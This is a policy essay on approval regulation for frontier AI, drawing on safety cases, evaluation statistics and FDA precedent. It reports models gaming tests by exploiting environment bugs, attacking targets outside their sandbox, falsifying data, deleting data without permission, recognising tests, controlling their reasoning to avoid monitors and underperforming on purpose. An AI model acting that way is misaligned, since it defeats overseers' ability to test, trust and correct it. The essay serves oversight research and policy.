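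The required security may not exist, though. RAND warned in its report on protecting model weights that if AI advances rapidly, adequate security will need far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. A regulator could set a standard that no developer can meet, which would amount to a ban on training, or accept a lower one and hope that the most capable attackers fail. Some secrets are also much easier to steal than a model. An employee can remember the main idea of a better training method, and a foreign developer who learns it could train its own model without the original weights.

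Pre-deployment approval cannot control open weights that are already on the internet. For future releases, the regulator can require approval before publication and set harder tests than for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. *Certified Safe* recommends that testers use the methods that would be available to people in the planned deployment. For open weights, these include fine-tuning, which can remove a model's safeguards. Requiring a permit to possess weights, as in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, would go further. Applicants would have to show that they know who their customers are, and it is hard to see how a developer could do this after publishing the weights.

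Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of extending such controls to everyone who holds a powerful model. They think rules on possession could threaten personal liberty, and they doubt the rules would work without intensive international coordination. If dangerous models do spread widely, they favor spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. Defenders would probably need frontier models for this, so a license that kept the best models from everyone could slow this work too.

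A license requirement for the leading developers therefore gains time. Suppose a regulator keeps a model with a dangerous skill off the market, and an open model with the same skill appears a year later from a developer outside its control. The refusal gains at most a year to repair software or prepare for an attack, or three months if the open model appears that soon. The gap has varied, but *Certified Safe* gives an example of how fast an advantage can disappear. On a widely used test of knowledge, the best model of 2021, with 280 billion parameters, did worse than Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023 whose weights anyone could download.

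Foreign developers don't need an American agency's permission to train a model abroad. The agency can forbid them to sell it to American customers without approval, which gives it some leverage over companies that want the American market. But a sales ban doesn't stop anyone from downloading open weights or using a model based abroad to attack an American target. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB*, who admitted to not having read the 2024 bill, complained that the bill seemed to treat America as the only country with real computers. The bill does include one international measure, which would require applicants to have a plan to prevent use of their models in places without adequate safety laws. This would restrict American models abroad but not foreign ones.

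Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes international institutions to go with national licensing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what countries do with nuclear material, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For AI, inspectors would most naturally track the hardware. The United Nations paper describes controls on the movement of AI chips, and changes to the chips that would help authorities monitor their use. These measures depend on the cooperation of countries that make or buy the chips, and they can't do much about an already trained model, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training one.

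All of these remedies weaken as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *Certified Safe* reports that the compute used for training has grown more than fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have improved capabilities at a similar pace. If algorithmic progress alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of four each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ in about 20 months and 10²⁴ in about 40. A cluster with a hundredth of the capacity at which the Biden order required owners to report could then complete the training in under 12 days at full capacity.

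As dangerous models become cheaper to develop, the regulator can lower the threshold, but then it has to oversee many more developers, most of them with harmless models and small compliance departments. If it keeps the threshold and watches only the frontier, anyone who can afford to develop a model with older dangerous capabilities can do so without review. *Certified Safe* rates this weakening of the threshold as another deep problem and recommends research into better ways of selecting models. Until such methods exist, the regulator should reserve full review for frontier models and require only a short set of tests for the most dangerous known capabilities in other models above a lower threshold. These tests would catch some of the cheaper dangerous models, but only if their developers obey the law.

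## Deciding what evidence an applicant must bring

A law that requires approval, at whatever stage, must also specify what the developer has to show. It can set a fixed list of tests with a passing score for each, or it can require a safety case, in which the developer argues that its model is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator has to work out in advance what might go wrong if the law uses fixed tests, whereas the applicant does most of that work in a safety case.

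### Fixed tests or a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Fixed rules are usually public, short and clear, so outsiders can check whether the regulator applies them consistently, and developers can tell whether they comply. But the regulator has to know which tests matter, and it has less information and expertise than the companies it regulates. Rules are also slow to change, and they give a developer that has met them no reason to do more.

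A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. The developer must explain why its test results, taken together, mean that the risk is acceptable, not just list the tests it ran. This makes gaps in the reasoning easier to see and lets the developer use new methods without waiting for the regulator to rewrite its rules.

Safety cases spread in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued that design rules had not encouraged companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, some regulators must now approve a safety case before licensing a company to build or operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety cases in these industries as a "through-life process", meaning that the operator keeps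 revising the case while the system is in use.

Safety cases have serious disadvantages. They can be long, technical and partly secret, and the decision depends on the regulator's judgment, so a weak case may get through. Critics say they give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues say most practitioners think safety cases work, but concede that there is little empirical evidence for this. They still expect the approach to suit frontier AI because nobody can yet specify which precautions are sufficient, and the few companies involved can afford to prepare safety cases.

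A regulator should probably require both fixed tests and a safety case. Fixed tests for the best-understood dangers, such as a model's ability to find security flaws in software, would stop a developer from choosing only tests that make its model look safe. In the safety case, the developer would then have to show why passing those tests is enough.

### A safety case for one model

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ operations and offered to anyone with a free account. They argue from inability, meaning that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. The table follows their sketch except for the last row, rebuttals, which they don't list as a separate part. A regulator should ask for rebuttals because an applicant has little reason to volunteer the best objections to its own case.

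| Part | What the applicant submits | What the regulator should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A description of the model, its safeguards and its users, with a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training; beyond that margin, the developer needs a new case | Will customers be able to exceed the margin without the developer noticing? |
| Claim | The chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year | Could any available evidence establish such a small number? |
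| Argument | Experts have identified the capabilities a model would need to cause such an event, and this model has none of them | Is the list complete? |
| Evidence | Test results and the code that produced them, the experts' findings, a report by outside testers, and a forecast of improvements after release | Did the testers try hard enough to draw out what the model can do? |
| Rebuttal | The main reasons the claim might be false, with the applicant's answers | Which objections has the applicant left out? |

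The argument divides into smaller claims, one for each dangerous capability. One might be that the model would not help a non-expert make a biological weapon. As evidence, the developer might submit a trial in which people with the model did no better at a harmless laboratory task than people without it. One rebuttal is that the participants had little practice with AI. The developer could answer by repeating the trial with trained participants, or by narrowing the claim. If it can do neither, the whole case fails, because the main claim depends on every smaller claim.

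Buhl and colleagues do not say that a case like this would be good enough, even for near-term models. An inability argument also stops working once a model acquires the capability. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use the capability to do serious harm. OpenAI has already reached this point in cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody knew how to assure the safety of such models reliably.

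Developers have begun to adopt safety cases anyway. In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. A regulator could build on this work, but it would have to judge for itself whether the arguments were sound.

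### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a model can do at full effort, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. A propensity test might check whether the model lies about unfinished work or ignores a restriction that is in its way.

Capability tests give the stronger evidence. If a model breaks into a test computer, it has the capability, and nobody needs to guess at its motives. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, but testers can strengthen this evidence by giving the model better tools and more attempts, and the regulator can then add a safety margin.

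Even so, a capability test can produce an unusable result. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, published its attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

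The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | METR reports none |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Because its own test had failed, it had to rely on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, to conclude that the model was not far beyond others of its time and could not fully automate AI research. A regulator whose rules required a time horizon below 40 hours could not have determined whether the model passed.

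Propensity tests are also limited because a model's behavior depends on the situation, and nobody can list all the situations it will meet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they explicitly ruled it out. Neither rate is the model's "true" tendency, since one change of wording made such a large difference.

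Unlike with capabilities, testers cannot solve this problem by trying harder, because putting more pressure on a model makes the situation more artificial and the result less informative about ordinary use. If the model behaves well, testers learn only that the situations they tried did not provoke misbehavior, although a single bad action is enough to show that it will sometimes misbehave.

Propensity tests are better for comparing models than for showing whether one is safe enough to approve, which is what a regulator has to know. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and simulated how two models would have continued them. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reasonable evidence that the newer model behaves better in this kind of work, but a model can misbehave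 half as often as its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release.

### How much 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no dangerous behavior. If the model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

At 95 percent confidence, the regulator can rule out any p that would make this result less than 5 percent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. To bring the limit down to 30 failures a day, the developer would need 100,000 clean trials.

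Whether 300 failures a day is tolerable depends on the kind of failure. At that scale, false claims to have finished a task are a nuisance, but attacks on hospital computers would be a disaster.

By the same arithmetic, testing alone could not establish the claim in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. At a million uses a day, a yearly risk of one in ten million allows a risk of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ per use. Showing this at 95 percent confidence would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ trials without a failure, or nearly 350 years at a million trials per second. The aviation industry avoids this problem by calculating risk from component failure rates, but that method is not available for a neural network.

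The limit of 3 in 10,000 also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. The developer then has only 100 independent observations, and the model could still fail in 3 percent of scenarios.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, had GPT-6 Astra carry out a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the rate for this task is probably between 0.10 and 0.27 percent. That estimate is precise, but it applies only to this task with these instructions. In another 20,000 runs, where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified nothing.

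Finally, the calculation applies to real use only if real use resembles the tests. Malicious users look for situations in which a model fails, and customers connect models to tools that the developer never tried. OpenAI reports that in especially difficult hacking challenges with tempting shortcuts planted outside the assigned target, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcuts 55.4 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

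### Models that can tell they are being tested

Tests cannot fully resemble real use if the model can tell the two apart. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and testers usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

Apollo's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra covered six test environments. At one high reasoning setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Given this level of awareness and only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

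The 10,000 clean trials could be much weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose, as a worst case, that it always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, only about 5,000 trials show how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, and the upper limit on its failure rate doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. If it recognizes 95 percent, 500 trials remain and the limit rises to 60 in 10,000, or 6,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. If it recognizes every test, the trials put no limit on its failure rate. The regulator would not know which case applied, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

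However, awareness of being tested does not prove that a model is behaving well for show. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK institute's exercises were all simulated, and Astra often considered that they might be and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they were fake, the results overstate the danger. The institute does not yet know how much this awareness affected the model's actions.

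More realistic tests reduce test awareness. In OpenAI's simulation based on past employee work, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 percent of cases, far less than in Apollo's environments but well above the 0.76 percent in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. A regulator could require tests built from real use and ask for separate results for the cases where the model's reasoning showed suspicion. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's own training guidelines go beyond this, calling for developers to track test recognition and set thresholds that block further progress.

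A legal limit on how often a model can mention being tested and still be approved would need care, because it would give developers a reason to train the model not to mention it. The measured rate would fall, but the model might still recognize tests as well as before.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Many of these findings depend on reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this is becoming less reliable. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. In one set of tests of whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time when the reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

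OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a capability test without its monitors noticing. This weakens the inability argument, since a low score is evidence of inability only if the model tried. However, the finding comes mainly from experiments in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

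That combination of better behavior and less readable reasoning is awkward for a regulator. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol and was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch the cheating and the attempts to conceal it, it would probably also catch something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

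GPT-6 Astra came out ten weeks later with fewer observed bad tendencies and reasoning that was harder to monitor. OpenAI credits improvements throughout the model's training, and that may well be the whole explanation. But successful concealment would also produce cleaner test results, so a regulator can't distinguish it from successful alignment training using test results alone.

### What a regulator could learn that an outside tester cannot

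METR concluded that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle this question, because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR had more access than most outsiders. OpenAI let it use the final model and a version without the usual restrictions, showed it the raw chain of thought, and shared information about internal incidents. OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, though, and under a confidentiality agreement it could have blocked METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

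A regulator with legal powers could demand much more, including training records. These would show whether the developer had penalized the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, which can teach it to hide its intentions. METR regards it as a good sign that OpenAI has avoided doing this, but nobody can verify that by questioning the finished model. The records would also show whether the developer had trained the model on scenarios close to the official tests, in which case a good score might mean only that the model had learned the test.

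Earlier versions of the model, which developers save during training, could show how its good behavior developed. Suppose an early version often cheats and rarely mentions being tested, while a later one never cheats but constantly mentions being tested. This should worry a regulator far more than a steady fall in cheating with no change in how often the model mentions being tested. OpenAI already makes some comparisons of this kind and found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning.

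Internal findings may be even more valuable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests based on the failures, and added more monitoring before restoring limited access. A regulator that read only the official test results would have missed the problem. This is also a reason to allow some tightly restricted internal use before the main release decision, because a complete ban would remove one of the best sources of evidence.

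A regulator could also spend longer on testing than Apollo's three days. More time would allow more trials, more varied scenarios, and tests the developer had never seen and so could not have trained on, though a model might still recognize that it was being tested.

No single company can compare developers well, because each sees mainly its own models. The UK institute based its hacking exercise on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It also knew of earlier incidents in which other companies' models had wrongly claimed their surroundings were simulated before acting outside their limits. So when Astra suggested that its targets were fake, the institute had reason not to treat this as a complete excuse. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer could use each company's incidents to design tests for all the others.

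These powers are most useful on the accepted-risk route, where the regulator only has to obtain evidence that the developer already has. Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that can see the laboratory but not all of its tests, a problem that compulsory disclosure would directly address. Disclosure works best if the developer cannot edit the records afterwards. OpenAI has recommended keeping transcripts of its agents' work in tamper-proof storage, which would let an inspector compare the application with what happened. A company could still avoid writing things down or skip a revealing test, so the law should set minimum requirements for testing and record-keeping.

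The powers help less on the undetected route. Sometimes a company has a warning sign that the people deciding on the release never see or don't understand. A regulator that reads the incident logs and knows what went wrong elsewhere may notice what they missed. In the earlier calculation, raising the regulator's chance of finding a missed danger from 10 to 30 percent would lower the chance of a dangerous release from 52 to 44 percent. Nobody knows whether an increase of that size is realistic, and it would require skilled staff whom regulators find hard to hire.

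Carpenter and Ezell analyze a harder case, in which the regulator sees every test but the tests miss the danger. Access to records does not solve this. OpenAI has all of Astra's training records, yet when it released the model it was still investigating why Astra had gained so much control over its reasoning. Research on a model's internal workings might eventually provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves or what it writes, and a regulator should secure the access needed to use such methods. Until they work reliably on frontier models, a misaligned model that left no trace in the records and behaved well in every test would probably escape the regulator's notice as easily as its developer's.

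## Making the decision and acting after approval

Even after it has the evidence, the regulator can mistakenly approve a dangerous model, or refuse or delay a safe one. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) calls these Type I and Type II errors, respectively. Better tests can reduce both, but with the tests it has, a regulator can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

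### Why wrongful refusals are harder to see

A wrongful approval eventually harms people. In September 2004 Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx after a trial in patients with colon polyps showed twice the usual rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that taking Vioxx instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003.

When a regulator wrongly refuses a drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. Critics of the FDA often mention beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached the United States late. The physician William Wardell estimated that the delay in introducing one of them, alprenolol, caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find the claim plausible but note that it wasn't based on a rigorous statistical method, and they knew of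 nobody who had confirmed or refuted it.

They had the same difficulty in their research. They could have counted drugs that the FDA rejected and other countries used successfully, but very few such drugs exist, because most drugs approved abroad eventually reach the American market. Nobody could list the drugs that every country wrongly rejected. So they measured only wrongful approvals, for example by checking whether a drug approved in the United States was later withdrawn in another highly developed country. This had happened to 6.1 percent of the 1,071 drugs in their sample. A company may also abandon a good product because it expects a refusal, and that loss never appears in the agency's records.

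Officials therefore have a personal reason to be cautious. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions others evaluate later, when they know more. This regulator limits or delays approval even when it is not waiting for new information. An AI regulator could make its refusals easier to judge by publishing the date of each application and decision, and by checking later what happened when a comparable model was released elsewhere.

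### A worked example

Suppose 5 percent of the models that developers submit are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 60 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. These figures are invented, but they show how to read a test result. Out of 1,000 models:

| Test result | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |
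| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Passing the test cuts the chance that a model is dangerous by only about half. A flag is a serious warning, but about three-quarters of the flagged models are safe, because safe models are much more common to begin with.

To decide, the regulator also has to put a value on the outcomes. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do harm valued at 1,000. A model that passed has a 2.3 percent chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm from releasing it is about 23. If a safe model would bring a benefit of 10, the expected benefit is 9.8, which is less than the expected harm, and the regulator should refuse. If a safe model would bring a benefit of 50, the expected benefit is 49, and the regulator should approve. The break-even benefit is about 23.

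The two cases have the same test result but differ in how much the model's benefits are worth compared with the harm it might do, which no test can measure. Somebody who valued the harm at 3,000 would refuse even the model with a benefit of 50, since the expected harm would be 69. Better tests would give a more accurate percentage, but people who agreed on the percentage could still disagree about the decision. Legislators should therefore say in the statute how the regulator is to weigh harms against benefits, or at least require it to publish the values it uses. Otherwise the officials who design the tests will make that judgment when they choose a passing score.

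In this example, testing affects the decision only if the benefit is between about 23 and 316. With a benefit of 50 and no test, the regulator would refuse every model, because the expected harm of 50 slightly exceeds the expected benefit of 47.5. The test lets it approve 875 of them. With a benefit of 10, it would refuse every model whatever the test result, and only a benefit above about 316 would justify approving a flagged model.

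All this assumes that the regulator knows how good its test is. If the test caught only 10 percent of dangerous models, it would flag them no more often than safe ones, and a model that passed would still have a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Nobody knows how often the test would catch a misaligned model that behaves well under testing. The 20 dangerous models that pass belong to the undetected route, and a regulator that relies on the test result will approve them however strict it is with the other 30.

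The benefit in this calculation should be the improvement over the models people already have. That improvement may be small for a version that differs little from its predecessor and will have a successor in seven weeks, which favors caution. But a regulator that reasoned this way about every version would hold back the whole series, and the combined loss would be large.

### What formal models predict about testing under a veto

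In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more than the regulator about its product but still isn't sure how good it is. The firm can submit the product, run another experiment or withdraw. Each experiment costs money, and the regulator sees every result. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm.

Firms with the most promising products and early results tend to submit first. The others give up or keep testing in the hope of better results. The regulator's veto deters firms from submitting the worst products, but the regulator often can't tell a product that just meets its standard from one that falls just short. As a result, the expected quality of the products it approves is often exactly the minimum it would accept. Applicants will not supply a safety margin, so an AI regulator that wants one has to build it into the standard.

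In the model, whether long testing arouses suspicion also depends on how much tests cost the firm. If they are cheap, the regulator may wonder why the firm didn't submit earlier. If they are expensive, the firm's willingness to continue suggests confidence, so the regulator approves more readily and makes more wrongful approvals. Carpenter and Ting's drug data partly support this. Among larger companies' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced companies were less likely to be withdrawn abroad later. The evidence was weaker for drugs with short development times, where the model predicts the opposite pattern.

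An AI regulator could draw these inferences only if the law made developers register their tests.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) examines whether a regulator should fix its standard before testing begins or decide as it goes along. In their model, the firm pays for research, the regulator decides, and both see the results. A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence demands too much, because evidence costs it nothing. The firm foresees this and stops its research sooner. If the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard, the firm does more research when early results are disappointing, and both sides are better off.

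A small example shows why. Say approval is worth $100 million to a developer, and a set of tests costs $30 million and has a 50 percent chance of success. If one success is enough, the developer expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 30 = $20 million, so it runs the tests. Now suppose it expects the regulator to answer a success by demanding another set with the same cost and odds. The first set then offers only a 50 percent chance of reaching a stage worth $20 million:

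0.5 × 20 − 30 = −$20 million

The developer never starts, and the public gets neither the evidence nor the product.

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, if research were free and delay did no harm, an approval standard fixed in advance would prevent both the approval of bad products and the rejection of good ones. When research is costly, firms give up too soon under every arrangement in the model, so too few good products are approved. Once the cost is high enough, society does best if the firm can make only one request for approval, which the regulator may refuse but can't answer by asking for more tests.

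This last result is a poor guide for frontier AI. The largest developers expect to earn so much from a model that the cost of testing will rarely deter them, though it might deter a smaller company. The result also depends on research being informative about whether the product is good or bad, which it may not be if an AI model recognizes that it is being tested. Another result fits AI better. When the regulator counts the cost of research as a loss to society and the firm badly wants approval, the regulator may do best to announce an especially strict standard, so that the firm doesn't waste resources testing an unpromising product. Testing a frontier model also risks an escape like the one in July 2026, and that risk strengthens the case for turning away poor candidates early.

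### The evidence on delay and deadlines

Economists have tried to measure the harm from wrongful refusals by estimating how many drugs never reached the market. Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt in 1973. He found that American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the 1962 amendments to US drug law and about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding ineffective ones.

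Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, and that many of the missing drugs might have been of little use, the kind Congress meant to keep off the market. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and two colleagues found that research had also become less productive in Britain, but less so than in the United States, so regulation probably explains part of the American decline. The size of that part and the value of the lost drugs remain uncertain.

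Congress later tried to speed up drug reviews with money and deadlines. Under the 1992 user-fee law, the FDA planned to hire 600 examiners with about $300 million from the industry over five years. The agency estimated that a company might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on the market. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

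Carpenter and two medical researchers, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, investigated whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe. According to Harvard Magazine, they used approval times for the new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have subsequent safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

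The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near the deadline is normal and not a sign of haste, and there are few drugs approved at other times to compare against.

In July 2008 Carpenter acknowledged mistakes the FDA had found, but he stood by his conclusion and said the agency's records contained errors too. According to the new figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

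Even if the link is real, the deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the last moment, and the doubtful ones would have had more problems anyway. The study therefore supports closer monitoring of drugs approved close to the deadline more strongly than it supports abolishing deadlines to make drugs safer. The three researchers wanted the agency to rely "more on staffing and less on deadlines" (quoted in Psychiatric Times) and expected reviews to stay just as efficient. The fall in review times doesn't contradict them, because the same law gave the FDA both the deadlines and the extra staff.

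### A review clock for models that last months

An AI regulator could work without a deadline, work to a target it may miss, or lose its veto when time runs out.

Open-ended review gives the regulator time to pursue a doubt. But when a model has a successor within months, an indefinite delay amounts to a refusal without the reasons or right of appeal that would come with a formal one. Open-ended review also encourages the endless demands for evidence that Henry and Ottaviani describe.

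Deemed approval solves the developer's problem but creates a worse one for the public, because models can be released without review. If an agency can review ten models before a three-month deadline and developers submit 18, eight are released unexamined. A developer could try to avoid scrutiny by applying when many others do. The rule can also cause wrongful refusals, because a reviewer who still has doubts near the deadline must refuse or lose the power to do so. The FDA is under less pressure because no law requires it to meet its deadlines, and it can still refuse approval after missing one.

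A fixed deadline that leaves the veto in place is the best of the three for a new frontier model. The time limit should start when the application is complete and pause while the developer answers questions. If the regulator misses the deadline, the model should stay at the level of use already allowed, the regulator should publish its reasons, and the developer should be able to ask a court for a decision. Deemed approval would be tolerable for small changes to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the regulator can reverse a mistake.

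A predictable delay also does less commercial damage than it might seem. If every developer's models wait ten weeks, customers always get them ten weeks late, but each model still gets its full time on the market. A developer loses much more if its wait is unpredictable or a foreign competitor doesn't have to wait.

The regulator can't commit itself completely to the agreed tests, because a new kind of danger may appear later. OpenAI's model for long tasks failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and a regulator bound by the original list of tests would have had to approve it. The law should let the regulator add a requirement when it can cite new evidence, and make it explain in writing what has changed.

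### Conditions, stages and incident reports

The regulator can approve a limited release, for example by restricting a model to verified customers, forbidding certain tools or capping the number of users. In the worked example, the regulator should refuse full release of a model that passed the test and had a benefit of 10. Suppose that limiting it to verified customers preserves 8 of the benefit and reduces the possible harm from 1,000 to 100. The expected benefit is then 7.8 and the expected harm 2.3, so the regulator should approve the limited release. Inspectors must be able to check the condition, and it must address the particular danger. Verifying customers helps against misuse, but a misaligned model can do damage even when working for an honest customer.

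An approval that requires the developer to do more research should lapse automatically if the results don't arrive by a set date. Otherwise an AI developer, like a drug company, would have little reason to hurry once its product was earning money.

Staged release produces evidence that laboratory tests can't. The tasks are real, so there is less reason to worry that the model is behaving well only because it has recognized a test. Suppose 1,000 customers each give a model ten tasks a day for 30 days, and none of the 300,000 tasks leads to a serious failure. If the tasks are independent and somebody would have noticed a failure, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 100,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about ten failures daily. The regulator should decide in advance what result would justify the next stage, and a model should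 not advance merely because a month has passed.

Later stages depend on incident reports. Carpenter and Ezell mention that the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee has called for a system like the FDA's for collecting reports of drugs' side effects. An AI version should include near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its permitted network and fails, because they give warning before any damage occurs. When the regulator receives a report about one model, it should also check others built on the same base model. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, since a careful developer with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one. If the regulator punished developers for high numbers, they would soon report less.

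### When an approved model changes

Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that was fully informed when it approved a model but never sees the modified version people use. Requiring full approval for every change would prevent this, but would delay urgent safety repairs and overwhelm the regulator.

A workable rule would require the developer to run a fixed set of tests on each new version and report the results to the regulator. A large enough change in the results would trigger a new review. Certain changes to the model, such as giving it new tools or more freedom to act without supervision, would trigger a review regardless of the results. The developer could make urgent repairs immediately and run the tests within days.

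Developers must compare each updated model with the last version that had a full review. Suppose a model could complete 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks when the regulator approved it, and an increase of five percentage points triggers a new review. If the developer updates the model once a month and each update adds four points, the model would reach 44 percent after six months. No update would trigger a review if the developer compared each version only with the previous one, but the second update would if the developer compared it with the approved version, because the model would have gained eight points by then.

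Customers' modifications are harder to track. If customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer can test the results, and the approval can require it to do so. Carpenter and Ezell leave open how much new methods of making models resistant to harmful modification will reduce the problem.

### Withdrawal, and why it fails for open weights

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) describes approval as "reversible at least in fact" because the FDA can remove a drug from the market. A developer can withdraw a model even faster if it runs the model on its own servers. But businesses may have come to depend on the model. A regulator will hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals use, particularly when doing so would also reveal its own mistake. The regulator can reduce the disruption by requiring the developer to keep the previous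 approved version ready, so customers can switch back within hours.

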